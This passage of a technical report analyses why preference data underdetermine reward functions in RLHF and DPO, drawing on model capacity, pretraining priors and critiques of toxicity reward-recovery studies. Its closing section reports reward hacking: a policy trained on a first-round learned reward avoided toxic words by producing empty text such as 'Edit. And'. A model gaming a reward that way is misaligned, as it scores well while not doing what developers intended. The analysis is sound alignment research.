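This is a capacity problem, and a larger model solves it. It is easy to detect because the small class's average loss never falls below 0.590, while the large class's reaches 0.529. This improvement is consistent with the nested-class argument because the compromise was not a perfect fit.

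Now suppose that nobody compares the polite but incorrect answer with anything. Three pairs remain, and the small class fits them perfectly only with a = 0 and b = 2. This reward function gives the polite incorrect answer a score of 2, the same as the best answer, although the incorrect answer's true reward is 0. Training a chatbot on this reward function would not favor correct polite answers over incorrect polite ones, and the developers could not detect the problem from the fit.

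The large class fits the same three pairs whenever a = 0 and b + m = 2. The polite incorrect answer scores b, which can be any number. Setting b = 0 gives the true reward function, b = 2 gives the small model's mistake, and b = 5 makes the polite incorrect answer score highest.

So the comparisons determine a single reward function for the small model, but it is wrong. The large model could learn the right one, but other reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. The small model's answer is unique only because restricting the class amounts to assuming that correctness and politeness contribute separately. If people had cared only about politeness, that assumption would have been true, and the small model would have found the right reward function from the same comparisons.

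### Fits that are nearly perfect

Real datasets are finite, and developers accept models that fit well enough. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the remaining ambiguity with the ε-optimal set, which contains every function in a given class that has an expected loss of at most ε on the training distribution.

For a fixed ε, the nested-class argument still holds, because a function's loss doesn't depend on its class. The argument can fail if we measure loss relative to the best function in each class. The compromise with a = b ≈ 0.87 is the best function in the small class, but its loss is 0.06 above the best in the large class, so a cutoff below 0.06 would exclude it in the large class.

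Statisticians call the set of nearly equally good models in a class its Rashomon set. How fast this set grows depends on the classes. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under a growth assumption, it grows exponentially through a hierarchy of increasingly complex classes. For example, one can sometimes keep splitting the branches of a good small decision tree and get many larger trees that are also good.

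The Rashomon ratio, a related measure, is the share of a class that fits well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) finds that this ratio, by contrast, falls as the class becomes more complex, for decision trees of depth 1 to 7 on 14 datasets and for linear models with one to four features on six datasets. This doesn't show that complex classes are less ambiguous, because the number of functions that fit can rise while their share falls. If the weights in the correct-and-polite example can only be whole numbers from −2 to 2, the small class has 25 reward functions, and one of them (4 per cent) fits the three remaining pairs. The large class has 125, and three of them (2.4 per cent) fit, but those three differ on the polite incorrect answer.

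### Texts that the model encodes alike

A larger model may also compute features that distinguish responses better. The usual reward model applies a final layer, or head, to the features φ(x, y) that the language model computes. If two responses have the same features, every possible head, even a nonlinear one, gives them the same score. More comparisons don't help, as with the features that recorded a response's length but not its accuracy. The developers have to change the features, either by training the rest of the network too or by starting from a different language model.

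#### Exact collapse is rare

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a decoder-only transformer, the standard type of language model, different texts produce different internal states at the last token with probability one. A reward head commonly reads this last-token state.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two texts' states as a function of the network's parameters. For the smooth components they consider, this function is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set of measure zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing parameters that separate the two texts. Randomly initialized parameters therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same state, and they show that gradient descent doesn't change this. They also found no two texts with the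 same state in billions of tests on six language models. The exceptions require something like giving two vocabulary items exactly the same vector, or rounding the model's numbers.

Even a small language model keeps enough information, in principle, to tell any two texts apart, but a reward head may not be able to use it. If correct and incorrect answers differ by only 0.001 in one direction of φ, a score gap of 2 requires a weight of 2,000 in that direction. Any accidental variation of 0.001 in the same direction would then also change other answers' scores by 2 points. Ordinary training has a limited number of steps and often penalises large weights, so it is unlikely to find such a solution, which would generalise badly anyway.

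#### Near-collapse

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sequences that differ only in a repeated last token get arbitrarily close final states as they grow longer. Eventually the difference is too small for the computer's number format to record, which is how a real system can lose the distinction while a theorem about exact arithmetic still holds. The paper also measures the effect in Gemma 7B, so it is not confined to tiny models.

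Models also learn poor vectors for rare words because they see too few examples of them. *TIDE* (2026) compares the internal states of a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters on 150 template sentences that differ in a single token. For some pairs of tokens, the states stay close through nearly all the layers, and for pairs of numerical tokens they stay close even in the last layer. This would make it harder for a reward model to distinguish two answers to an arithmetic problem that differ only in the final number, although the paper does not test reward models.

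*TIDE* also gives a bound showing that the effect of a larger model depends on where the capacity is added. If the earlier layers produce nearly the same state for two tokens, no later feed-forward layer, however wide, can separate them without also magnifying small differences between other inputs. Tien and colleagues' scratching robot had a similar problem, which was solved by adding one well-chosen input but not by adding units.

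#### Larger models that don't contain smaller ones

The nested-class argument also may not hold when a larger model brings better features, because it assumes that the large class contains the small one. This is true when we add a term to a formula and roughly true when we widen a network and train all of it. It need not be true when developers replace one pretrained language model with another and train only the head. For example, there is no guarantee that weighted sums of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features can reproduce every weighted sum of GPT-2's 768.

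Switching models can therefore eliminate a wrong fit. Suppose a language model's only relevant feature is cp, whether the answer is both correct and polite. With a weight of 2, it fits the three remaining comparisons perfectly and gives the polite incorrect answer its true reward of 0. But a model whose only relevant feature is p, whether the answer is polite, also fits them perfectly with a weight of 2, and it gives that answer a reward of 2. Each model has a unique best fit, and we cannot use the comparisons to choose between the models.

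### Pretraining as a prior

When several reward functions fit equally well, the choice between them depends on what the learner favoured beforehand. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two reward functions R₁ and R₂,

P(R₁ | data) / P(R₂ | data) = [P(R₁) / P(R₂)] × [P(data | R₁) / P(data | R₂)].

If reward functions R₁ and R₂ predict the same choice probabilities for every compared pair, their likelihood ratio is 1 for any number of comparisons. A learner that initially assigns R₁ nine times the probability of R₂ will still do so after a million comparisons.

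Neural networks have no explicit prior of this kind, but their features have a similar effect. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculate what happens to the score of an unseen response when a reward model with fixed features takes one small training step on a comparison. The change is proportional to

φ(new) · (φ(winner) − φ(loser)),

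so the new response gains if its encoding resembles the winner's more than the loser's.

In the correct-and-polite example, suppose training starts with all weights at zero and no comparison includes the polite incorrect answer. The large class then learns b = m = 1, which gives that answer a score of 1, halfway between its true score and the small model's mistaken one. If the language model represents "correct and polite" more prominently, with a value of 3 instead of 1, the score falls to 0.2, and if the value is one third, the score rises to 1.8. All three reward models fit the comparisons perfectly, and they differ only in which features pretraining made prominent.

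How a model computes its score can matter just as much. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. One kind computed the score with a separate head, and the other was DPO's implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable it has become since the start of training. In the comparisons, the winning responses agreed with a statement and the losing ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. The models with a head also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models ranked them correctly only about 2 per cent of the time. The data, the loss and the underlying language models were the same, so neither capacity nor the comparisons explain the difference.

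#### The case for relying on it

A learner has to favour some reward functions over others, and a preference learned from large amounts of human writing is probably better than an arbitrary one. It is also more specific than a general preference for simplicity, which cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether pretraining creates a useful preference. They built 20 classification tasks whose training sentences fit two rules equally well. One rule was about grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was about the surface of the text, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They then used sentences on which the rules disagree to see which rule a model had learned.

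"Learning Which Features Matter" (Warstadt et al., 2020) compared 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, with the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Models with little pretraining could learn a grammatical rule when the training data fit no other rule. When the data also fit a surface rule, they strongly preferred the surface rule, and only the published model favoured the grammatical one with some regularity. More pretraining also reduced the number of examples fitting only the grammatical rule that a model needed before it switched to that rule.

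This is good evidence that a model can represent the intended feature long before it relies on that feature over others. However, the evidence comes from sentence classification, not rewards, and the models differed mainly in amount of pretraining rather than number of parameters.

Training on human feedback may strengthen the preference further. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) found that models trained on human feedback data handled ambiguous tasks better than ordinary language models. This was somewhat surprising, since their developers had trained them to follow instructions, not to resolve ambiguity. They may have done better because some of the training prompts combined an unclear instruction with examples that clarified it. If so, people supplied the missing information earlier, in a different dataset.

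Pretrained models can also help identify where the ambiguity lies. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022) reports that they could select unlabelled examples whose labels would resolve it. A person still has to provide the labels, so the model doesn't need to favour the correct interpretation by default.

#### The case against

Pretraining can also favour a reward function that nobody intended. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) follows up an observation about two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

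Ten leading reward models scored answers to 27 positive questions and 27 negative ones, such as what is the worst thing ever. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models from which the reward models were built. They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

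In a second dataset, training on roughly 100,000 or more comparisons mitigated the difference between reward models based on Llama and Gemma. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though that group used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its preferences.

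Extra data removed some of the differences, so part of what Christian and colleagues measured was a prior that evidence could outweigh. Where the gap persists, the comparisons probably contain little about the choice between freedom and love, so the answer depends on the base model. Neither answer is obviously a mistake, but the developers did not choose the one the model gives.

Llama and Gemma language models did not converge as they grew larger. Christian and colleagues compared their word probabilities in 21 pairings, covering 1 to 70 billion parameters. Relative to Gemma, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in every pairing, and the gap grew with the size of either model, with one exception. They did not train reward models at the larger sizes, so the gap after preference training might behave differently. Still, if greater size simply made models better at capturing what people want,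 one would expect their preferences to move closer together.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) separates the effects of pretraining and size more directly, by measuring how strongly language models generalise over a taxonomy that the researchers insert into the training data. Models with more pretraining on general text mostly generalised more strongly. But when the amount of inserted data was held fixed, larger models generalised less, both among Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and among OLMo 2 models with 1 to 7 billion. The paper tentatively suggests that larger models can memorise the examples instead. The task is far from reward modelling, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger model has a better prior.

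Held-out comparisons from the same source will not reveal that a prior is wrong, just as they did not reveal the mistakes in Tien and colleagues' reward models.

### When the reward model and the policy differ in capacity

RLHF uses two models, and they need not be the same size. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. DPO has no separate reward model. It treats

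λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

as the score of a response, where π is the language model being trained, π₀ is the original one and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it. The rewards that DPO can express are therefore limited by the policies that the language model can represent.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effects of these limits when comparisons are unlimited and training is perfect. It judges each policy by its expected true reward minus the drift penalty.

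One of their constructions has three responses. Suppose a formal answer and a casual answer are equally good, with a reward of 1 each, and an answer that awkwardly mixes the two styles has a reward of 0. A restricted reward model can score answers only by a weight times their formality, so the mixed answer always scores halfway between the others. A restricted policy has the same limitation in its log-probabilities. If the original model picks each answer a third of the time and λ is 0.1, the resulting policies have these values:

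| What is restricted | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Only the policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Only the reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When only the policy is restricted, RLHF learns the correct rewards and then searches for the best available policy. The restricted policy can't avoid the mixed answer while keeping the formal and casual answers equally likely. It can do so by nearly always answering formally, which is still worth 0.89 after the penalty for drift. DPO instead searches for the policy whose implied scores best match people's choices. People choose the formal and casual answers equally often, so DPO makes them equally likely. The restriction then makes the mixed answer just as likely, so the policy stays where it started.

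When only the reward model is restricted, it again gives all three answers the same score, so training against those scores cannot improve the policy. DPO can represent the best policy directly and finds it.

Shi and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. If the reward class contains the true reward function, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If it doesn't, but the policy class contains the best policy, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too limited, the two methods do equally well when the classes can express the same rewards, and otherwise either can do better.

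Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's own responses can help DPO when the reward and policy classes are both limited. It doesn't always help when only the policy class is limited, even with a sampling method designed for the purpose. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, DPO settles on the same poor policy with or without the new comparisons.

#### Restricted models can reverse preferences

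DPO can make a restricted policy worse than it was before training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, and raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits the one-point gap between them. The implied scores are then close to 1, −1 and 0, so the best response gets the lowest score. With λ set to 1 and a policy that initially picks each response with equal probability, the expected true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85.

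Every label in this example follows the true reward function, and there can be any number of labels. When the class used in a Bradley–Terry fit excludes the true reward function, training finds the closest match on the pairs in the dataset, so the result depends on which pairs people compare. A policy class that could represent all three rewards would not force this reversal.

However, extra capacity in only one of the models is not guaranteed to help. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the reward class gains a function that fits the comparisons better but doubles the true rewards. A severely restricted policy trained on this function drifts further than it should and performs worse than the policy DPO produces. The loss is only a few millionths of a point, so the case matters mainly as a counterexample.

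#### Which model needs more capacity?

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model scores a finished response, while the policy generates one token at a time. After each token, the ideal policy must account for how good the possible continuations are and how likely the original model is to produce them, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. This would explain why developers often get acceptable results from reward models much smaller than their policies.

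The argument is about representing the best policy, which takes more than ranking answers correctly. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The models identified the valid route in 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs but generated no valid routes. A language model may therefore have enough capacity to judge answers that it cannot generate.

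To test their predictions, Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the "true" reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its head and last block. RLHF did better with the true reward and the restricted policy, while DPO did better with the restricted reward model and the full policy. With both restricted, RLHF did worse. These results agree with the theory but don't isolate the effect of capacity, because the experiment compared the true reward itself with a reward model that had to learn from a limited dataset.

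With limited data, a separate reward model can have an advantage over DPO even when neither the reward class nor the policy class is too small. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, a reward model that looks for a sparse solution has an error of at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because the ideal policy combines the reward with the original model's probabilities, and that combination depends on many features.

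If 10 of 4,096 features matter, the bounds after 10,000 comparisons are about 0.09 for the reward model and 0.41 for DPO, ignoring constants. Beyond about 200,000 comparisons, the bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model. Both models have the same number of parameters in this task, so the reward model's advantage comes from correctly assuming that few features matter.

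## What happens when rewards are inferred from small language models?

The evidence about small models comes from experiments that try to recover a known reward function from a language model's outputs. Researchers first train the model on that function with RLHF, then compare the function they infer with the original. Two papers by overlapping teams report such experiments on toxicity, and the claim about small models comes from the later one.

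### A toxicity reward recovered from two Pythia models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used two Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model with PPO, using a toxicity classifier's scores as the true reward. They took non-toxic outputs from the models after this training as good examples and toxic outputs from before it as bad ones.

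The reward they tried to recover was linear,

R̂(o) = w · h(o) + b,

where h(o) is the language model's internal representation of a text o. They froze the language model and learned only w and b.

Their max-margin method looks for weights that score the good examples above the bad ones by as much as possible. If x is the good text's score minus the bad text's score, the basic loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative. A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 lowers the loss by 1, and a pair in the wrong order with the same gap raises it by 2. In the main experiments, they used a penalty factor and a minimum margin of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one, so the two runs differed in more than model size.

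This loss does not determine the scale of the scores, which depends on whatever limit the algorithm puts on the weights, or the zero point b, which cancels in every pair.

The data were 2,000 sentences from the Jigsaw collection of online comments, half of them toxic, with 500 held back for testing. The recovered reward classified 84.15 per cent of sentences correctly with the 70M model and 88.52 per cent with the 410M model.

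The paper's own breakdown of the errors gives lower figures. On the test set, the 70M reward model recognised 99.2 per cent of the non-toxic sentences but only 50 per cent of the toxic ones, which averages to 74.6 per cent. The 410M reward model recognised 74.0 and 95.2 per cent, or 84.6 per cent overall. (The headline figures can't be single results on 500 sentences anyway, since 84.15 per cent of 500 is not a whole number.)

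The choice of cutoff may explain much of the discrepancy. The breakdown appears to count a sentence as toxic if its score is below zero. With the 70M model, non-toxic sentences scored 11.1 on average and toxic ones 1.1, so a typical toxic sentence scored slightly above zero and was counted as non-toxic. If the scores were normally distributed with the reported means and spreads, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would classify about 83 per cent of sentences correctly for the 70M model and about 91 per cent for the 410M model. The larger model still does better, but a good part of the smaller model's error comes from placing the cutoff at zero, when the loss does not determine where zero falls.

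Joselowitz and colleagues also repeated the procedure with outputs from RLHF runs that had barely reduced toxicity. The 70M reward model gave average scores of about 406 and 407 to the two kinds of sentence, and it classified every sentence as non-toxic because every score was positive. The two averages were 1.2 standard deviations apart, so a cutoff between them would have separated the groups better than chance, whichever group scored higher.

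The researchers also tested the recovered rewards by using them to retrain the original language models. For the 70M model, the probability of a toxic continuation on a standard set of prompts was 12.4 per cent before RLHF, 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the 410M model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. So the 70M model's recovered reward worked as well as the true one, at least for reducing toxicity. The 410M model is a weaker test because even the true reward barely reduced its toxicity.

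### Eight reward models from one run

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward model after each of 60 rounds of training on the 70M model. Eight of these reward models had an F1 score above 0.80 but scored the same texts differently. (F1 combines the share of positive classifications that are correct with the share of actual positives that are identified.) Some gave toxic sentences strongly negative scores, while others gave non-toxic sentences strongly positive ones.

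Joselowitz and colleagues "view the non-identifiability of rewards as a strength". They think the eight models reflect different human preferences, such as a more cautious attitude to toxicity, and that a developer could choose the one that suits the task or combine several.

But some of these differences may come only from the free constant. Suppose one model gives a toxic sentence −10 and a non-toxic one 2, and another gives them −2 and 10. Adding 8 to each of the first model's scores produces the second's, even though the first model appears to punish toxicity and the second to reward politeness. Differences in scale don't change which text scores higher either.

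Comparing how the eight models order pairs of texts, especially texts unlike the training data, would show whether they disagree in substance. F1 scores don't measure this, and they can be fairly high even when a model detects no toxic text. If non-toxic is the positive class, a model that labels every text non-toxic gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data.

The eight models are also successive stages of a single run, so they may differ because training had not settled. The experiment has no matching set of 410M reward models, so it cannot show whether the variety shrinks as the language model grows.

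### Putting a probability distribution over rewards

Bou and colleagues measured this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* (ICLR 2026). They wanted a distribution over all the reward functions that could explain a model's behaviour, and a single number for how wide that distribution is.

Their main experiments used six language models: Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, SmolLM with 135 million and 360 million, and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained an "expert" version of each model to avoid toxicity and paired its continuation of a prompt with the original model's. They treated the expert's continuation as preferred in every pair.

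In principle, this method can recover a reward. Pukdee and colleagues' result for pairs drawn from two sources implies that the fitted score is the logarithm of a ratio, the expert's probability for a text divided by the original model's. If the expert is the best policy for a reward R\* with drift penalty λ, this log ratio equals R\*/λ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Unlimited pairs would therefore recover the toxicity reward up to scale and those constants, provided that PPO found the best policy and the features could express the log ratio.

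In practice, the label shows which model wrote a text, not which text is less toxic. Even on prompts chosen as high-risk, only about 12 to 26 per cent of the original models' continuations were toxic. In most pairs, then, both texts were probably harmless, and a reward model could identify the expert's text only from other features of its writing. Bou and colleagues note that the smallest expert, Pythia-70M, may have shifted too far from its starting point, so its pairs may have contained more such features than the other experts' pairs.

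#### The prior, the likelihood and the posterior

The reward is again linear, R(o) = θ · φ(o). The features φ(o) are the language model's internal states, averaged over the text, rescaled to have the same spread, and then held fixed.

Before seeing any data, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ₀². This is the prior. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry probability of each pair,

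P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(α θ · Δφ), where Δφ = φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)

and α is a fixed number. Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all the pairs gives the posterior, up to a constant.

This posterior has no simple formula, so they approximated it with a mean-field variational posterior. This gives each weight an independent normal distribution, with means and variances adjusted to bring the joint distribution as close as possible to the true posterior in KL divergence.

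They measure the width of the result by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. With independent weights this is simply

log det = Σ log σᵢ², summed over the weights,

so two weights with variance 1 give 0, and two with variance 0.5 give about −1.39. More negative values mean a narrower posterior, a change they call posterior contraction.

They split the pairs into five equal rounds. The first round starts from the prior, and each later round uses the previous round's posterior as its prior. Every round gets 3,000 steps of optimisation.

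### Results with 1 and 8 billion parameters

The larger of the six models generally had higher pairwise accuracy. The smaller ones were sometimes "calibrated but uninformative", meaning that their stated probabilities were about right but they ranked texts poorly. Bou and colleagues take this as a sign of "persistent non-identifiability at lower capacities".

They later added Llama-3.1-8B and a second task, helpfulness, where an existing reward model played the part of the true reward.

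| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| F1 on single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores above a randomly chosen bad one. The 8B model is clearly better at separating individual texts by toxicity, but it hardly improves on helpfulness.

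The log-determinant nevertheless fell by similar amounts on both tasks, 388 on toxicity and 406 on helpfulness. If it measured how well the data identified the intended reward, one would expect it to change more where the reward model improved.

#### More weights, lower log-determinant

The log-determinant is a sum with one term for each weight, so it can be lower for a model with more weights even if that model has learned less about each one. The reward has as many weights as the language model's hidden size, which is the length of its internal state. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists hidden sizes of 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also gives 4,096 for its 8B model.

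On toxicity, the log-determinant per weight is therefore −897/2,048 = −0.44 for the 1B model and −1,285/4,096 = −0.31 for the 8B model. On helpfulness, it's −0.38 and −0.29. By this measure, the posterior contracted less in the larger model on both tasks. If both models started from the same prior, changing its variance would shift their figures by the same amount and leave the ordering unchanged.

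The number of weights also grows with model size in the Pythia family. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 512 for the 70M model, 1,024 for 410M and 2,048 for 1B.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that the 8B model's reward is more ambiguous, because how fast a posterior contracts doesn't depend only on ambiguity. We can see the other factor by working out what each comparison contributes.

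### How much a comparison tells us about the weights

Take one comparison, set α to 1, and let p be the probability the model gives to the choice that was made. The log-likelihood is log p. Its slope with respect to the weights is (1 − p)Δφ, and its curvature is −p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves, the faster other weights lose plausibility as we move away from the best ones. Adding up over all comparisons gives the logistic information matrix,

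I(θ) = Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ.

The prior adds 1/σ₀² to each diagonal entry. Near the best fit, the inverse of the total is approximately the posterior's covariance matrix.

For any direction v in the space of weights, the information is Σ p(1 − p)(v · Δφ)². This is zero exactly when v · Δφ = 0 for every pair, which is the rank condition again. Along such a direction, the exact posterior stays as wide as the prior however much data is added. The log-determinant can still fall without limit, because the posterior keeps narrowing in the other directions.

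The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model assigns both choices equal probability, about 0.105 when it assigns one choice 88 per cent, and about 0.01 when it assigns one choice 99 per cent. So a reward model that predicts choices confidently gets less information from each pair, which could be one reason for the weaker contraction per weight in the 8B model.

#### Weak features can have well-determined weights

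Suppose a small model has only one relevant feature, which appears in exactly one text of every pair and barely affects choices, with a true weight of 0.1. The model predicts choices correctly 52.5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the information about the weight is 10,000 × 0.525 × 0.475, or about 2,494, and the typical error in the weight is 1/√2,494, or about 0.02.

Suppose a larger model has a much better feature, with a true weight of 3. The model predicts 95.3 per cent of choices correctly, but the information is only about 452 and the typical error in the estimated weight is 0.047.

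The small model here is calibrated but uninformative in the sense Bou and colleagues describe. Its weight is unambiguous, and in absolute terms the data determine it more precisely than the larger model's. But its features carry little information about the reward, which this report calls a lack of capacity. Calling the problem non-identifiability suggests the wrong remedy.

#### Contraction happens with any labels

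Bou and colleagues treat a steady fall in the log-determinant as evidence that non-identifiability is shrinking, and a rise as a warning that the data conflict or the reward is misspecified. But the labels affect the information matrix only through the fitted probabilities p, and each comparison's weight in that matrix, p(1 − p), is never negative.

For their approximation, the best-fitting variance of each weight after a round satisfies

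1/σᵢ²(new) = 1/σᵢ²(old) + α² Σ ⟨p(1 − p)⟩ Δφᵢ²,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the new posterior. The right-hand side can't be smaller than 1/σᵢ²(old). If the optimisation works, every variance therefore falls or stays the same in every round, whatever the labels are.

If the expert's text were preferred in a random half of the pairs, the posterior would still contract, but around a reward function that scores everything about the same. The fitted weights would stay near zero and the predictions near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. Contraction is a reasonable measure of how much data the learner has seen, but it can't be used to detect conflict or misspecification.

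### What independent weights leave out

The approximation has a more serious problem. The earlier pairs of a long correct answer and a short wrong one determine only the sum w₁ + w₂ of the weights on correctness and length. With 1,000 such pairs, and the correct answer preferred in 88 per cent of them, every entry of the two-by-two information matrix is about 105. Adding a prior with variance 1 raises the diagonal entries to 106 and leaves the others at 105.

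| Posterior | Typical uncertainty in w₁ + w₂ | Typical uncertainty in w₁ − w₂ | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.10 | 1.41 | −5.4 |
| Independent weights | 0.14 | 0.14 | −9.3 |

The exact posterior correctly leaves the difference w₁ − w₂, which determines whether a short correct answer is preferred to a long wrong one, as uncertain as it was before the data. Under the approximation with independent weights, this difference appears to be known to within 0.14, and the log-determinant is lower than that of the exact posterior. An auditor who relied on the approximation would see strong contraction and little uncertainty about the one comparison that the data cannot settle.

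Margossian and Saul (2023) prove the general result for a normal posterior in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*. The best independent approximation sets each variance to one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix (here 1/106), so the off-diagonal entries don't affect the approximation. They show that it never overstates an individual variance or the posterior's overall volume, and understates the volume whenever the weights are correlated.

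The size of the error depends on the correlations. Margossian and Saul analyse a case in which every pair of weights has the same positive correlation. The error in the volume, averaged over the weights, then disappears as the number of weights grows, even though each variance is still too small by a constant factor. The log-determinants of −897 and −1,285 could therefore be close to the exact values or far off. The logistic posterior is also only approximately normal.

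Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study almost exactly the situation in the table, a linear regression with two inputs that are always equal. They prove that independent weights make predictions too uncertain, on average, for data like the training data. The predictions are too certain for inputs in many other directions, which is a problem for auditing a reward because an auditor most needs a warning on unfamiliar inputs.

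Bou and colleagues report that their uncertainty, measured by the variance of the reward, rises on unfamiliar texts, with a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. When they planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, the variance distinguished the affected outputs from the others with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.88, compared with less than 0.6 for a toxicity classifier.

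This makes the variance a useful warning sign, but much of the correlation follows from how the variance is calculated. With independent weights, the variance of a text's score is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ². If the σᵢ² are similar, this is roughly proportional to the squared distance of the text's features from the training average. The variance would therefore be high for unusual texts even if the labels were random. It would not flag a familiar-looking text with an unfamiliar combination of features, such as a short correct answer.

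### Five rounds against one

The strongest numerical evidence in the paper for reducing ambiguity is a comparison of one round with five on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| F1 on single texts | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space". But splitting data into rounds cannot have this effect by itself. For data D₁ to D₅,

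P(θ | D₁, …, D₅) ∝ P(θ) × P(D₁ | θ) × … × P(D₅ | θ),

and it makes no difference whether we multiply the terms one at a time or all at once. With exact inference, five rounds and a single pass over the same pairs give the same posterior. For a normal posterior with fixed information, even the approximate variances come out the same, because the diagonal entries just add up.

So the gain must come from more data, more optimisation or a quirk of the approximation. Five rounds used 15,000 optimisation steps, while one round used 3,000, assuming it had the usual settings.

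More data seems the likelier explanation. Elsewhere the paper contrasts sequential updates with "single-round inference", and its example is a policy trained on the posterior after round one, which was based on only a fifth of the pairs. The log-determinants are also roughly consistent with this explanation. If the prior variance is 1, a log-determinant of −196 over 2,048 weights means that a typical weight's inverse variance has risen from 1 to about 1.10. Five times as much information would raise it to about 1.50, for a log-determinant of about −833, not far from −897. This rough calculation treats all the weights alike and can't exclude the other explanations. A fair test would fit all the pairs at once for 15,000 steps.

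Under the same assumption about the prior, a typical weight still had about 80 per cent of its original standard deviation after five rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that non-identifiability was eliminated. Predictions can still be good when individual weights are uncertain, but in that case the log-determinant is the wrong measure.

### Reward hacking after the first round

The rounds' effect on behaviour is more persuasive. Bou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with PPO, using the mean of each round's posterior as the reward. With the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by abandoning the topic. One completion read, in full, "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, the text stayed fluent and relevant, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

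This is reward hacking, where a policy scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The learned reward clearly improved in some way after the first round. The width of the posterior did not directly make the difference, because PPO used only the mean.

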